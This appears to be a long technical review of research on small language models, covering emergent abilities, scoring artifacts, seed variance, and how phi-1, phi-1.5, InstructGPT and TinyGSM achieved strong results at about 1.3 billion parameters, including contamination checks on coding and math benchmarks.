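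The results reported by Deshpande and colleagues cast doubt on their conclusion that pretraining helps models with as few as 1.25 million parameters. Pretraining raised the average GLUE score of one model of that size from 47.98 to 48.22 but lowered another's from 48.69 to 47.20. The gains were much clearer in some larger models. A 6.1-million-parameter model improved from 45.93 to 50.23, and the best model, with 13 million parameters in four layers, improved from 47.15 to 60.67. The benefit did not depend on size alone, since two models of about 12 million parameters with very narrow embeddings scored slightly lower after pretraining.

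The same experiments tested whether scaling formulas hold for tiny training runs. Above about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a simple power law predicted the best achievable loss almost perfectly, and ten times as much compute lowered the loss by 28%. Below that point, the curve was flatter and fitted poorly. A single model shape often remained the best over a wide range of budgets, so the best loss fell in jumps. The break comes very early in training, after about 20 seconds of work for an A100 chip at 35% of its peak speed. Every finished model in the main comparison had used nearly four times that much compute or more. The break is mainly a reason not to predict the performance of larger models from the very smallest runs.

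Deshpande and colleagues also trained ten of their model shapes on unfiltered text. All ten did worse on GLUE questions limited to the child-directed vocabulary, by 3% to 20%. Seven also did worse on the ordinary GLUE questions, where broader training should have helped. One likely reason is that unfiltered text needed a vocabulary of 29,000 tokens instead of 19,000. In such small models, a large embedding table leaves few parameters for the rest of the network.

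### Matching a model six times larger

Members of the same group then studied models that generate text. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) trained 36 models of 1 million to 165 million parameters, using a similar vocabulary filter. For their main comparison, they trained two models, of 100 million and 165 million parameters, on 22 billion tokens. They tested these two zero-shot (without fine-tuning or worked examples) on eight sets of questions about grammar, common sense and the meaning of sentences. Random guessing would score 0.45.

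The 165-million-parameter model averaged 0.64 on questions within the restricted vocabulary. Pythia 1B, an open model that is six times as large and was trained on unrestricted text, averaged 0.62 on the same questions and 0.61 on the full tests.

This result depends heavily on one test, RTE, which measures whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The small model scored 0.79 on the filtered RTE questions and Pythia 1B scored 0.50. Without RTE, the small model's average falls to 0.62 and Pythia's rises to 0.63. Pythia did better on science questions, physical common sense and grammar. Coming close to a much larger model is impressive for the small model's size, but the evidence that it did better is weak.

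The advantage also disappeared outside the restricted vocabulary. On the full tests, the small model averaged 0.56, about the same as the similarly sized Pythia 160M at 0.57. The small model did not learn from examples in the prompt either, and its average on seven of the filtered tests fell from 0.62 with no examples to 0.54 with four.

### A search below 28 million parameters

In *Design and Analysis of few Million Parameter Transformer-based Language Models*, Hsiao and Dutta (2025) pursued the harder goal of finding the smallest transformer, with at most 28 million parameters, that could write simple English covering broad general knowledge. They trained their models on 52,671 Simple English Wikipedia entries, about 9.7 million words, from the data for BabyLM, a competition in training models on limited text.

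The best design, chosen by its loss on the training text, had eight layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. Those were the largest depth and width tested, so it is unclear whether a larger model would have a lower loss. A model can also lower its loss on the training text by memorizing it.

Hsiao and Dutta's model mostly memorized its training text. After 169 passes over the entries, it could complete three selected passages word for word. When Hsiao and Dutta slightly reworded the beginnings, it could no longer reproduce the endings, although it sometimes got a date right. They then fine-tuned it on two rewordings of each of 100 entries. It completed all 200 of these correctly, but only 42 of 100 new rewordings. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had the same trouble with biographies that appeared in only one wording in their training data. For general knowledge, then, a model of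 this size can store a few million words of text without being able to do much with them.

### A storyteller on a $10 chip

A language model for a narrow enough domain can run on very cheap hardware. In July 2026 a developer known as slvDev released esp32-ai, which runs a 28.9-million-parameter TinyStories model on an ESP32-S3, a microcontroller meant for devices such as smart plugs. The chip costs less than $10, according to TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?*, and the model generates 9.88 tokens per second offline. Circuit Digest's *ESP32-S3 Runs a 28.9-Million-Parameter LLM, Borrowing a Memory Trick From Google's Gemma* (2026) reports that the largest language model previously run on comparable hardware had about 260,000 parameters.

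About 25 million of those 28.9 million parameters are in a lookup table in the chip's slow flash storage, and the model reads only six rows of it, about 450 bytes, for each token. The transformer core has 556,000 parameters. With 4-bit weights, the whole model takes up 14.9 megabytes. The table lowered the loss by 0.098 compared with a model that had a core of the same size but no table. But the final loss on TinyStories was 2.48, worse than the 2.08 of Eldan and Li's one-million-parameter model. The comparison is inexact because the models use different vocabularies, but the chip's model probably performs more like a model with one million parameters than one with 28.9 million.

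The project's first model writes short, mostly coherent stories but cannot answer questions. The second, Barista, has 8.9 million parameters and answers questions about making espresso.

### Simple words or fewer subjects

TinyStories has easier wording and narrower subject matter than web text. In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) dispute that the childlike wording explains its success. They argue that text that is easy to read is not necessarily easy for a model to learn.

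Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite two billion tokens of educational web pages in shorter sentences and more common words, while keeping the subject matter the same. They then trained models of six sizes, from 28 million to 500 million parameters, on either the original or the rewritten text. The simpler text was easier to predict, especially for the smallest models. After fine-tuning on seven language-understanding tasks, however, models trained on either version scored about the same. Without fine-tuning, models trained on the simpler text did better on grammar, while those trained on the original text did better on world knowledge and on keeping track of things in a passage.

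Easier wording alone therefore seems to reduce the required model size only a little. Velasco and Roque did not test story writing or models as small as the smallest TinyStories ones, so wording may matter more in those cases. But narrower content better explains most of the reduction in size. Models need more parameters to learn broader language, and a few million are enough for fluency only when the language is about as narrow as that of stories for young children.

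It is much less clear whether training first on simple text helps a model with general tasks. Muckatira and colleagues' model lost its advantage on ordinary questions, but Deshpande and colleagues' encoders often did better on them after training on restricted text and then fine-tuning. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would give two identical models the same compute, train one on simple text before ordinary text and the other only on ordinary text, and compare them on general tasks. Eldan and Li suggested a more modest use, training a customer-service chatbot on invented calls. With other Microsoft researchers, they soon used model-written text to train phi-1 for programming.

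## Whether abilities appear at a threshold

Grammar and consistency improved gradually as the TinyStories models grew. Some other abilities have seemed absent from every model below a certain size. If such cutoffs were fixed, careful training could not give a smaller model those abilities.

### Abilities that seemed to need very large models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near chance and then rises steeply. They collected dozens of examples from published results, including these:

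| Ability | Smallest model that showed it | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Solving math word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Benefiting from fine-tuning on instructions | FLAN, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
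| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Adding eight-digit numbers better by writing out the steps, after fine-tuning | LaMDA, 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

A model with one to three billion parameters would be large enough for only the last ability. But the cutoffs are very rough, because each family of models came in only a few sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. GPT-3 had no model between the last two sizes, so the rise from 8% to 80% could have come anywhere in that range.

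The table records what models could do in 2022, and Wei and colleagues did not think its cutoffs were fixed. On 14 tasks, PaLM (62 billion parameters) beat chance while LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Other researchers soon showed that instruction fine-tuning could help an 11-billion-parameter model. Human raters also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of much larger models.

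### How scoring can create a jump

Some of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all k tokens of an answer right with probability pᵏ. For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
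|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

As accuracy per token rises smoothly from 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers goes from 11% to 60%. The models in the first two rows would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions, even though the second makes fewer mistakes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) tested this explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. As the models grew, accuracy on the longer answers jumped, but the number of token changes needed to correct each answer fell smoothly. With enough test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on accuracy. The researchers also found that over 92% of the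 reported jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. They did not claim that all jumps are illusions.

Partial credit makes progress easier to see and predict, but it doesn't make a wrong sum useful. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 may have only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. The rise from 11% to 60% is therefore a real improvement for someone who needs the correct sum.

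A small model therefore needs higher accuracy per token when its answers are longer. To get 60% of answers fully right, it needs an accuracy per token of 0.60 for one-token answers, 0.95 for ten-token answers and about 0.995 for hundred-token answers. A small model can become useful for sorting messages long before it can write a correct program.

The calculation also assumes that every token in an answer is equally hard, which is often wrong. Suppose a model gets the first of ten tokens right 5% of the time and each of the others 95% of the time. Its average accuracy per token is 86%, but it gets only 3% of whole answers right. If it then learns to get the first token right 95% of the time too, the share of whole answers it gets right jumps to 60%, but the average rises only to 95%, which makes a sudden gain in ability look small.

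Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found a similar pattern in saved versions of the open language model OLMo. In a translation task, OLMo learned to predict the second token of an answer before it learned to predict the first. The researchers also trained a 2.4-million-parameter transformer to continue several interleaved series of numbers, and scored it by the size of its errors. It gradually got better at continuing the first series it was given, but its ability to resume an earlier series from a label alone appeared suddenly, after about ten million training examples. Because this jump appeared on a continuous score, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain every jump.

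### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion to 3 trillion tokens, using the same tokenizer and the same mixture of English and Chinese text for all three. They tested each model on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens during training.

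Scores on eight tasks, including trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, improved from the start of training. On the other four tasks, which were MMLU, GSM8K and a similar Chinese test for each, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved. Models with the same loss had about the same scores on all 12 tasks, regardless of their size or how many tokens they had trained on.

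Du and colleagues then trained 28 more models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. These models' scores followed the same curves, and all stayed close to chance on the four harder tasks.

The threshold did not come from all-or-nothing scoring, because on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart the probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, improved earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. On a four-option test with correct answers spread evenly across the options, a model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. This weakens part of the case made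 by Schaeffer and colleagues, who had used the Brier score to argue that some jumps disappear under continuous scoring.

### What the threshold means for small models

More training text can get a small model past the threshold. The 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on up to 500 billion tokens scored near chance on MMLU, but the one trained on 3 trillion tokens passed the threshold. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens did not. By the 6 × N × D rule, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed between 4.5 × 10²¹ and 2.7 × 10²² FLOP to pass, which is 11 to 70 times less than the GPT-3 model in the table above. Overtraining therefore helps small models with hard tasks as well as lowering their average loss.

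A model can pass the threshold only if it is large enough to reach a loss that low. The loss formula gives an estimate of the smallest such size, but the estimate is extremely sensitive to the threshold. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a model given unlimited text needs about 245 million parameters to reach a loss of 2.4, about 820 million to reach 2.2, and about 6.9 billion to reach 2.0.

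Differences of that size can easily come from the tokenizer or the text. If one tokenizer fits 10% more text into each token than another, equally good predictions have a 10% higher loss per token. Du and colleagues warn that losses from different training texts are not directly comparable, and suggest testing models on a shared text and correcting for vocabulary size. The value of 2.2 is therefore useful for comparing models within their study but is little help in estimating the minimum size elsewhere.

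Models with equal loss can differ in ability, even when the loss is measured on the same text. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on later tasks. The abilities that appeared in phi-1 after fine-tuning suggest that fine-tuning can also bring out an ability without much change to general loss.

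The average loss over all the training text can also hide a threshold in one part of it. Berti and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, the model memorized almost none of them, even after each fact had appeared thousands of times. For a given share, models below a certain size also learned little from the biographies. Both thresholds appeared in the loss on the biographies, which is a continuous measure. For a small model, increasing the share of the most important text may therefore work as well as adding parameters.

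### Success can depend on the random seed

Most studies train one model of each size. But training involves chance, because the random seed determines a model's initial parameters and often the order of its training text. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random seed to see how much the seed matters.

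In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models scoring high and others failing almost completely. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, as did their average score. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump if one model happened to fail and the next larger one happened to succeed.

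There was also a minimum depth, because one-layer models never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that choose which earlier tokens to use. In models with eight heads per layer, runs began to succeed at three layers, but only larger models succeeded in most runs.

To test larger models without pretraining each one, the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and reset the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained 80 versions of each on mixtures of news text and MMLU-style questions. When the questions made up 10% of the text, some of the smaller models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while the rest scored 25% or more. When the questions made up more than 20% of the text, all 80 of the smaller models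 scored around 25% or higher. All the larger models reached that level when the questions made up 10%.

This experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of size than it seems. The larger models went through their training text five times and the smaller ones only twice, so size was not the only difference. Much of the gap in scores also came from whether a model had learned to answer with a valid option, since guessing among the options scores 25%. A small model that scores near zero on a multiple-choice test may be failing more because it hasn't learned the answer format than because it lacks the knowledge.

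The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on MMLU answers instead of accuracy, but their ordinary training losses formed a single group. This limits the conclusion from Du and colleagues' results. Training loss may predict the typical score well, but close to a threshold, two models with nearly the same training loss can have different abilities.

Larger models don't always learn the right rule, either. In a third experiment, the researchers trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler, wrong one. On sentences where the two rules gave different answers, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

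### Why some abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why abilities appear suddenly and why chance plays a role. The study used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. It included ten models of each size, trained with different random seeds, and 154 versions of each model saved throughout training.

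The tests covered four simple abilities: copying the end of a repeated string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Each ability had one prompt and counted as present when the correct token became the model's most likely next token.

At the smaller sizes, some of the ten models never learned to copy the string. All ten succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied a lot between seeds. Each time a model learned the string, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version and the next. More text would not necessarily have helped the models that failed, since the smallest had already trained on around 20,000 tokens per parameter.

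The jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. For each new token, an attention head gives a weight to every earlier token. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterward, one head focused on the previous token and another on the token to copy. The model needed both heads to do this, so learning only one of them barely improved its answer.

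To test whether these patterns caused the new ability, the researchers copied them from the version just after the jump into the version just before it. Copying the patterns from up to 16 heads, and changing nothing else, recovered most of the improvement. This is much stronger evidence of a causal link than the timing alone.

Researchers trained transformers on artificial puzzles with known patterns. In one puzzle, each output depended on only three of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model found the right bits for another output. When the researchers pushed the attention heads toward the correct positions, the model learned almost immediately. The right bits were much harder to find in longer inputs and easier to find with more heads, so a larger model may succeed more often partly because it has more heads.

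If the explanation is right, some kinds of training should speed up the search. Baherwani and colleagues first trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences and then on 10 billion tokens of web text. These models learned to complete repeated words sooner than models trained only on web text, but did not consistently learn to continue lists sooner. The test used only four seeds, so the results are promising but preliminary.

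The main weakness of this evidence is that all four abilities are very simple and all the language models have fewer than one billion parameters. Nobody has shown that new attention patterns explain when models start to improve on MMLU or GSM8K, which need many facts and skills at once. Many small jumps could combine into a smooth curve, which may be why average loss falls steadily even when individual abilities appear suddenly.

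### What a minimum size means

Researchers still disagree about whether abilities emerge suddenly, as van Duijn and colleagues note. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp jump on any of 12 tests across thousands of released models. But if models trained in different ways jump at different sizes, their average score will rise gradually. The most plausible view is that scoring methods produced many of the early reported jumps, that some others are real, and that where these occur depends on the training text, the number of tokens and chance.

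A minimum size therefore has to be defined for a particular success rate, as well as a task, a score and a recipe. The smallest size at which any run succeeds could be much lower than the size at which nine runs in ten succeed. One failed run is weak evidence that a model is too small. If 30% of runs succeed, a single attempt will probably fail, but five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. Even ten successes in ten runs, the result at 160 million parameters in the copying test, are compatible with a true success rate of only about 74%.

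Which minimum matters depends on the developer's goal. Halving a model's size while keeping the same number of tokens per parameter cuts its training compute to a quarter. If half of the smaller runs succeed, a developer who keeps training until one works will use, on average, half the compute of one run at the larger size. This could make sense for a cheap model with one task, but it is much less attractive for a general-purpose model, which needs many abilities. If each run had an independent 90% chance of learning each of ten abilities, only about 35% of runs would produce a model with all ten.

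## What 1.3-billion-parameter models have done with careful training

In 2022 and 2023, several models with about 1.3 billion parameters became the standard examples of what careful training can do. Human raters preferred OpenAI's InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Microsoft's phi-1, phi-1.5 and TinyGSM models beat much larger, conventionally trained models on tests of programming, common sense and arithmetic. All of them depended on larger models or paid human raters, which their parameter counts do not reflect.

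### Human feedback and InstructGPT

GPT-3 is a base model, so it tends to continue a request instead of carrying it out. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and trained them further in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors, known as labelers, wrote good responses to prompts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these responses.
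2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses from the models. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which predicts the response people would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts adjusted each model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. The researchers mixed in some pretraining text so that the models would not lose other abilities.

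Labelers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 at all three model sizes.

Most of the prompts came from customers trying an earlier InstructGPT model on OpenAI's website. About 46% asked for a piece of writing, such as a short story about a bear at the beach, and 11% asked for ideas. Only about 6% asked the model to classify something or to answer a question from a given text. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

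The finding is about how well a response suits a request, mostly in tasks with no single right answer. A large part of GPT-3's disadvantage was that nobody had trained it to respond to requests. When the 175-billion-parameter model had the same training, labelers preferred its responses to the original's 85% of the time. The training did not make the 1.3-billion-parameter model more reliable about facts. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common false beliefs, it did slightly worse than a plain GPT-3 model of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models improved.

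The ranking reversed on a task with a more definite answer. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. An InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters, possibly a different version from the one labelers rated, succeeded 2.5% of the time. Plain GPT-3 succeeded 1.1% of the time at that size and 38.5% of the time at 175 billion parameters.

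### Textbook-style data and phi-1

Microsoft's phi-1 tested whether better training text could replace size and compute in programming. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, argued that ordinary code is poor teaching material. Many files make sense only alongside other files, consist mostly of settings, or bury their logic in functions with little explanation. The researchers put together three collections to replace it:

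- Filtered code, about 6 billion tokens. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples of public Python code by how much they would teach a beginner. The researchers trained a classifier on these ratings and used it to select the best files from a collection of over 35 billion tokens.
- Synthetic textbooks, less than 1 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 wrote these, with the topic and intended reader varied from prompt to prompt, an idea taken from TinyStories.
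- Synthetic exercises, about 180 million tokens. GPT-3.5 wrote about 880,000 short Python functions, each with a description of what it should do.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model went through the filtered code and textbooks about eight times, for 51 billion tokens. This took 770 hours of A100 time, or about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Fine-tuning on the exercises took another seven hours on eight chips. The researchers trained a 350-million-parameter version the same way, and retrained it without some of the ingredients to see what each contributed. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval.

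| Training text | 350 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.19% | – |
| Filtered code | 17.68% | – |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.12% | 29% |
| The same, then exercises | 45% | 50.6% |

The model in the top row was trained on about 200 billion tokens, by which point its score had stopped improving. Training on filtered code produced a higher score with only about 75 billion tokens, which reduced training compute by more than 60%.

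HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each problem is worth 0.6 percentage points. Filtering helped the smaller model solve nine more problems, but the textbooks added only four, which could easily be chance. The exercises made up under 3% of the training text but added about 41, roughly three times as many as filtering and the textbooks combined.

Ordinary code models of about this size did far worse. SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion parameters and 236 billion training tokens, scored 14.0%, and CodeGen2-1B scored 10.3%. Even before training on the exercises, the larger phi-1 model scored twice as high as SantaCoder with about a quarter of the training compute. After that training, it scored slightly above the 47% that Gunasekar and colleagues list for GPT-3.5, which had written the exercises. But phi-1 works mainly in Python, which leaves more of its limited capacity for the language being tested.

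### What the larger phi-1 model could still do better

After fine-tuning, the 350-million-parameter model was only about nine problems behind a model with almost four times as many parameters. The difference was more noticeable on tasks unlike HumanEval. Gunasekar and colleagues asked both models, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model as it was before the exercises, for a program that moves a ball around the screen using the PyGame library:

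- The 350-million-parameter model had roughly the right logic but called the wrong PyGame functions.
- The larger model without the exercises used some suitable functions but did not follow the logic of the request.
- The larger model with the exercises got both right.

When asked for a window with buttons, the first two models invented function calls, and the third made only a small mistake in the window's text. The exercises did not use either of these libraries, so what the larger model knew about them must have come from pretraining, and fine-tuning made that knowledge easier to use. These examples are hand-picked, so they illustrate a difference between the sizes but don't measure it.

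Even the fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model was very sensitive to wording. It could write a neural network with three layers but failed when prompted for four. Adding a line that imported the PyTorch library fixed this. In another prompt, it treated "x stays unchanged" as an instruction to set x to zero. Long prompts and grammatical errors also made its answers worse, probably because nearly all of its training exercises were short and cleanly written.

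### How much phi-1 owed to exercises like the test

Because the exercises have the same format as HumanEval, some of them might be near copies of test problems. Gunasekar and colleagues first looked for 13-word sequences that appeared in both and found matches for four test problems, all coincidental. This check misses reworded problems, so they also compared the meaning and structure of the code. They then removed up to 354,000 exercises, about 40%, and fine-tuned the model again on the rest.

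The table shows the results of the most aggressive removal. StarCoder, in the last column, has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens.

| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1 without similar exercises | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a similar exercise | 116 | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| Without one | 48 | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

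After the removal, phi-1 leads StarCoder by six problems, down from 15, which Gunasekar and colleagues still call a large margin. Before the removal, phi-1 solved one fewer than StarCoder of the 48 problems unlike any exercise, so its whole lead came from the other 116. The pattern is similar under a narrower definition of similarity. Phi-1 solved 82% of the 71 problems with the closest matches and StarCoder solved 58%, while on the other 93 they solved 27% and 29%. Similar exercises can't fully explain why phi-1 did worse on the problems without close matches, because those problems were also harder for StarCoder.

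The researchers also had a separate team write 50 unusual problems without seeing the exercises, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. phi-1 scored 52%, the 350-million-parameter version 45%, and the larger model trained without the exercises 37%. The paper describes phi-1's result as "significantly higher" than StarCoder's, but StarCoder scored 51%, only one percentage point lower.

phi-1 is therefore about as good as StarCoder on unfamiliar short Python problems, and clearly better only on familiar ones. That is still striking, because StarCoder's training took about 230 times as much compute, although StarCoder was also trained on many other programming languages.

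### Synthetic text for common sense in phi-1.5

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the same method from Python to the broader subjects of common sense and general knowledge. For phi-1.5, they kept phi-1's architecture and its 7 billion tokens of data, and added about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic, textbook-style text on 20,000 topics in areas such as science and daily life. Training used 150 billion tokens in total, counting repeats, and took 1,500 A100-hours and about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

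Li and colleagues trained another 1.3-billion-parameter model only on filtered web pages and code, to compare synthetic text with ordinary text. OPT-1.3B and Falcon-RW-1.3B are earlier, conventionally trained models of the same size.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 23.2% | 61.0% | 41.5% | – | under 3% | 0% |
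| Falcon-RW-1.3B | 28.2% | 60.7% | 46.6% | 25.9% | under 3% | 0% |
| Filtered web only | 32.9% | 60.4% | 47.8% | 30.9% | under 3% | 17.2% |
| phi-1.5 | 44.4% | 73.4% | 47.6% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4% | 69.1% | 57.1% | 45.3% | 14.6% | 12.8% |

In WinoGrande, a model must identify which of two things a sentence refers to, and in HellaSwag, it must choose the most plausible continuation of a scene. For GSM8K, phi-1.5 wrote a short program for each problem, and a computer ran it to get the answer.

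Synthetic text helped much more with reasoning than with broad knowledge. Phi-1.5 scored 40.2% on GSM8K, while the web-only model scored under 3%. It also doubled the web-only model's score on HumanEval but did no better on HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues say depends more on memorized knowledge. Llama 2 7B, with over five times as many parameters, still scored clearly higher than phi-1.5 on HellaSwag and MMLU. This fits the measurements of storage capacity, since cleaner text may use a model's capacity better but cannot give a small model the storage of a large one.

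Filtering also helped on its own. The web-only model used only 15% of the web collection behind Falcon-RW-1.3B but did better on most tests. Li and colleagues trained a third version on a mixture of web and synthetic text. It scored 44.6% on GSM8K and 41.4% on HumanEval, higher than phi-1.5 on both, but it was also trained on twice as many tokens, so the web text may not account for all of the improvement.

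### Grade-school mathematics with TinyGSM

*TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023), published three months after phi-1.5, focused on a single test, GSM8K. The test comes with 7,473 training questions, which Liu and colleagues considered too few for fine-tuning a language model. They showed these questions to GPT-3.5 and asked for similar ones, each with a Python program that solves it. About a third of the new questions contain irrelevant details, to make the models harder to distract.

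The dataset contained 12.3 million problems, or 1.8 billion tokens, and cost about $3,600 to produce. The researchers threw out programs that would not run but did not check whether the answers were right. They then fine-tuned phi-1.5 and two smaller models pretrained on the same data.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% on GSM8K, the 350-million-parameter model 65.9%, and the 125-million-parameter model 63.1%. All three beat the ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which scored 56.8%. With data this closely matched to the task, using ten times as many parameters raised the score by only about five percentage points. Adding the last third of the training problems also barely raised it.

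To improve accuracy further, Liu and colleagues added a second model, called a verifier, which estimates whether an answer is correct. They sampled 48 answers to each GSM8K training question from the first model, the generator, marked each answer right or wrong by its final number, and trained the verifier on these marked answers. On a test question, the generator writes 48 answers and the system submits the one the verifier rates highest.

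| Verifier | 125-million generator | 350-million generator | 1.3-billion generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one answer | 63.1% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| 125 million | 68.9% | 68.8% | 71.7% |
| 350 million | 67.3% | 71.3% | 78.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 76.1% | 79.2% | 81.5% |

Choosing well among the generated answers mattered because, for 94% of the questions, at least one of 32 answers from an early version of the largest generator was correct. A small generator with a large verifier also did better than a large generator with a small verifier, scoring 76.1% against 71.7%.

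The 81.5% score came from two 1.3-billion-parameter models and 48 attempts per question, though it is often quoted as the score of a single model that size. Writing and checking 48 answers uses about as much compute as one answer from a 125-billion-parameter model, since 2 × 48 × 1.3 billion is about 125 billion. GPT-3.5 scored 77.4% with one answer per question, so the comparison is uneven. The two small models still need far less memory than a 125-billion-parameter model.

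Liu and colleagues also checked their 11 million different questions for copies of GSM8K test questions and found only 22 that shared a 13-word sequence with the test, ignoring numbers. They acknowledge that this check cannot find paraphrases. The largest pair scored 75.6% without further training on SVAMP, a set of 1,000 arithmetic problems worded to confuse models, so the skill carries over to problems from another source, although SVAMP's problems are generally built on easier questions than GSM8K's.

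Researchers still train on TinyGSM. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of models that generate a whole block of text at once, fine-tunes models of up to one billion parameters on 65 billion tokens from the dataset.

### Testing on new questions

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether models had merely learned the GSM8K benchmark. They paid people to write 1,205 similar questions, known as GSM1k, without help from language models. Annotators asked to pick the one new question out of five succeeded 22% of the time, barely better than guessing. People given 15 minutes solved slightly more of the new questions than of the old ones, so GSM1k is probably no harder.

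| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 32.4% | 27.4% |
| phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.5% | 17.0% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.6% | 2.5% |

The phi-1.5 score on GSM8K is lower here than in Microsoft's report because Zhang and colleagues used the same prompt for every model and had the models answer in words instead of writing programs. On the new questions, phi-1.5 scored five points lower, a drop of about a sixth. The drop is too large to plausibly be chance, and phi models of nearly every size showed one. But most of phi-1.5's ability was real, since it still solved many more of the new questions than Gemma 2B did, and about ten times as many as Pythia 12B.

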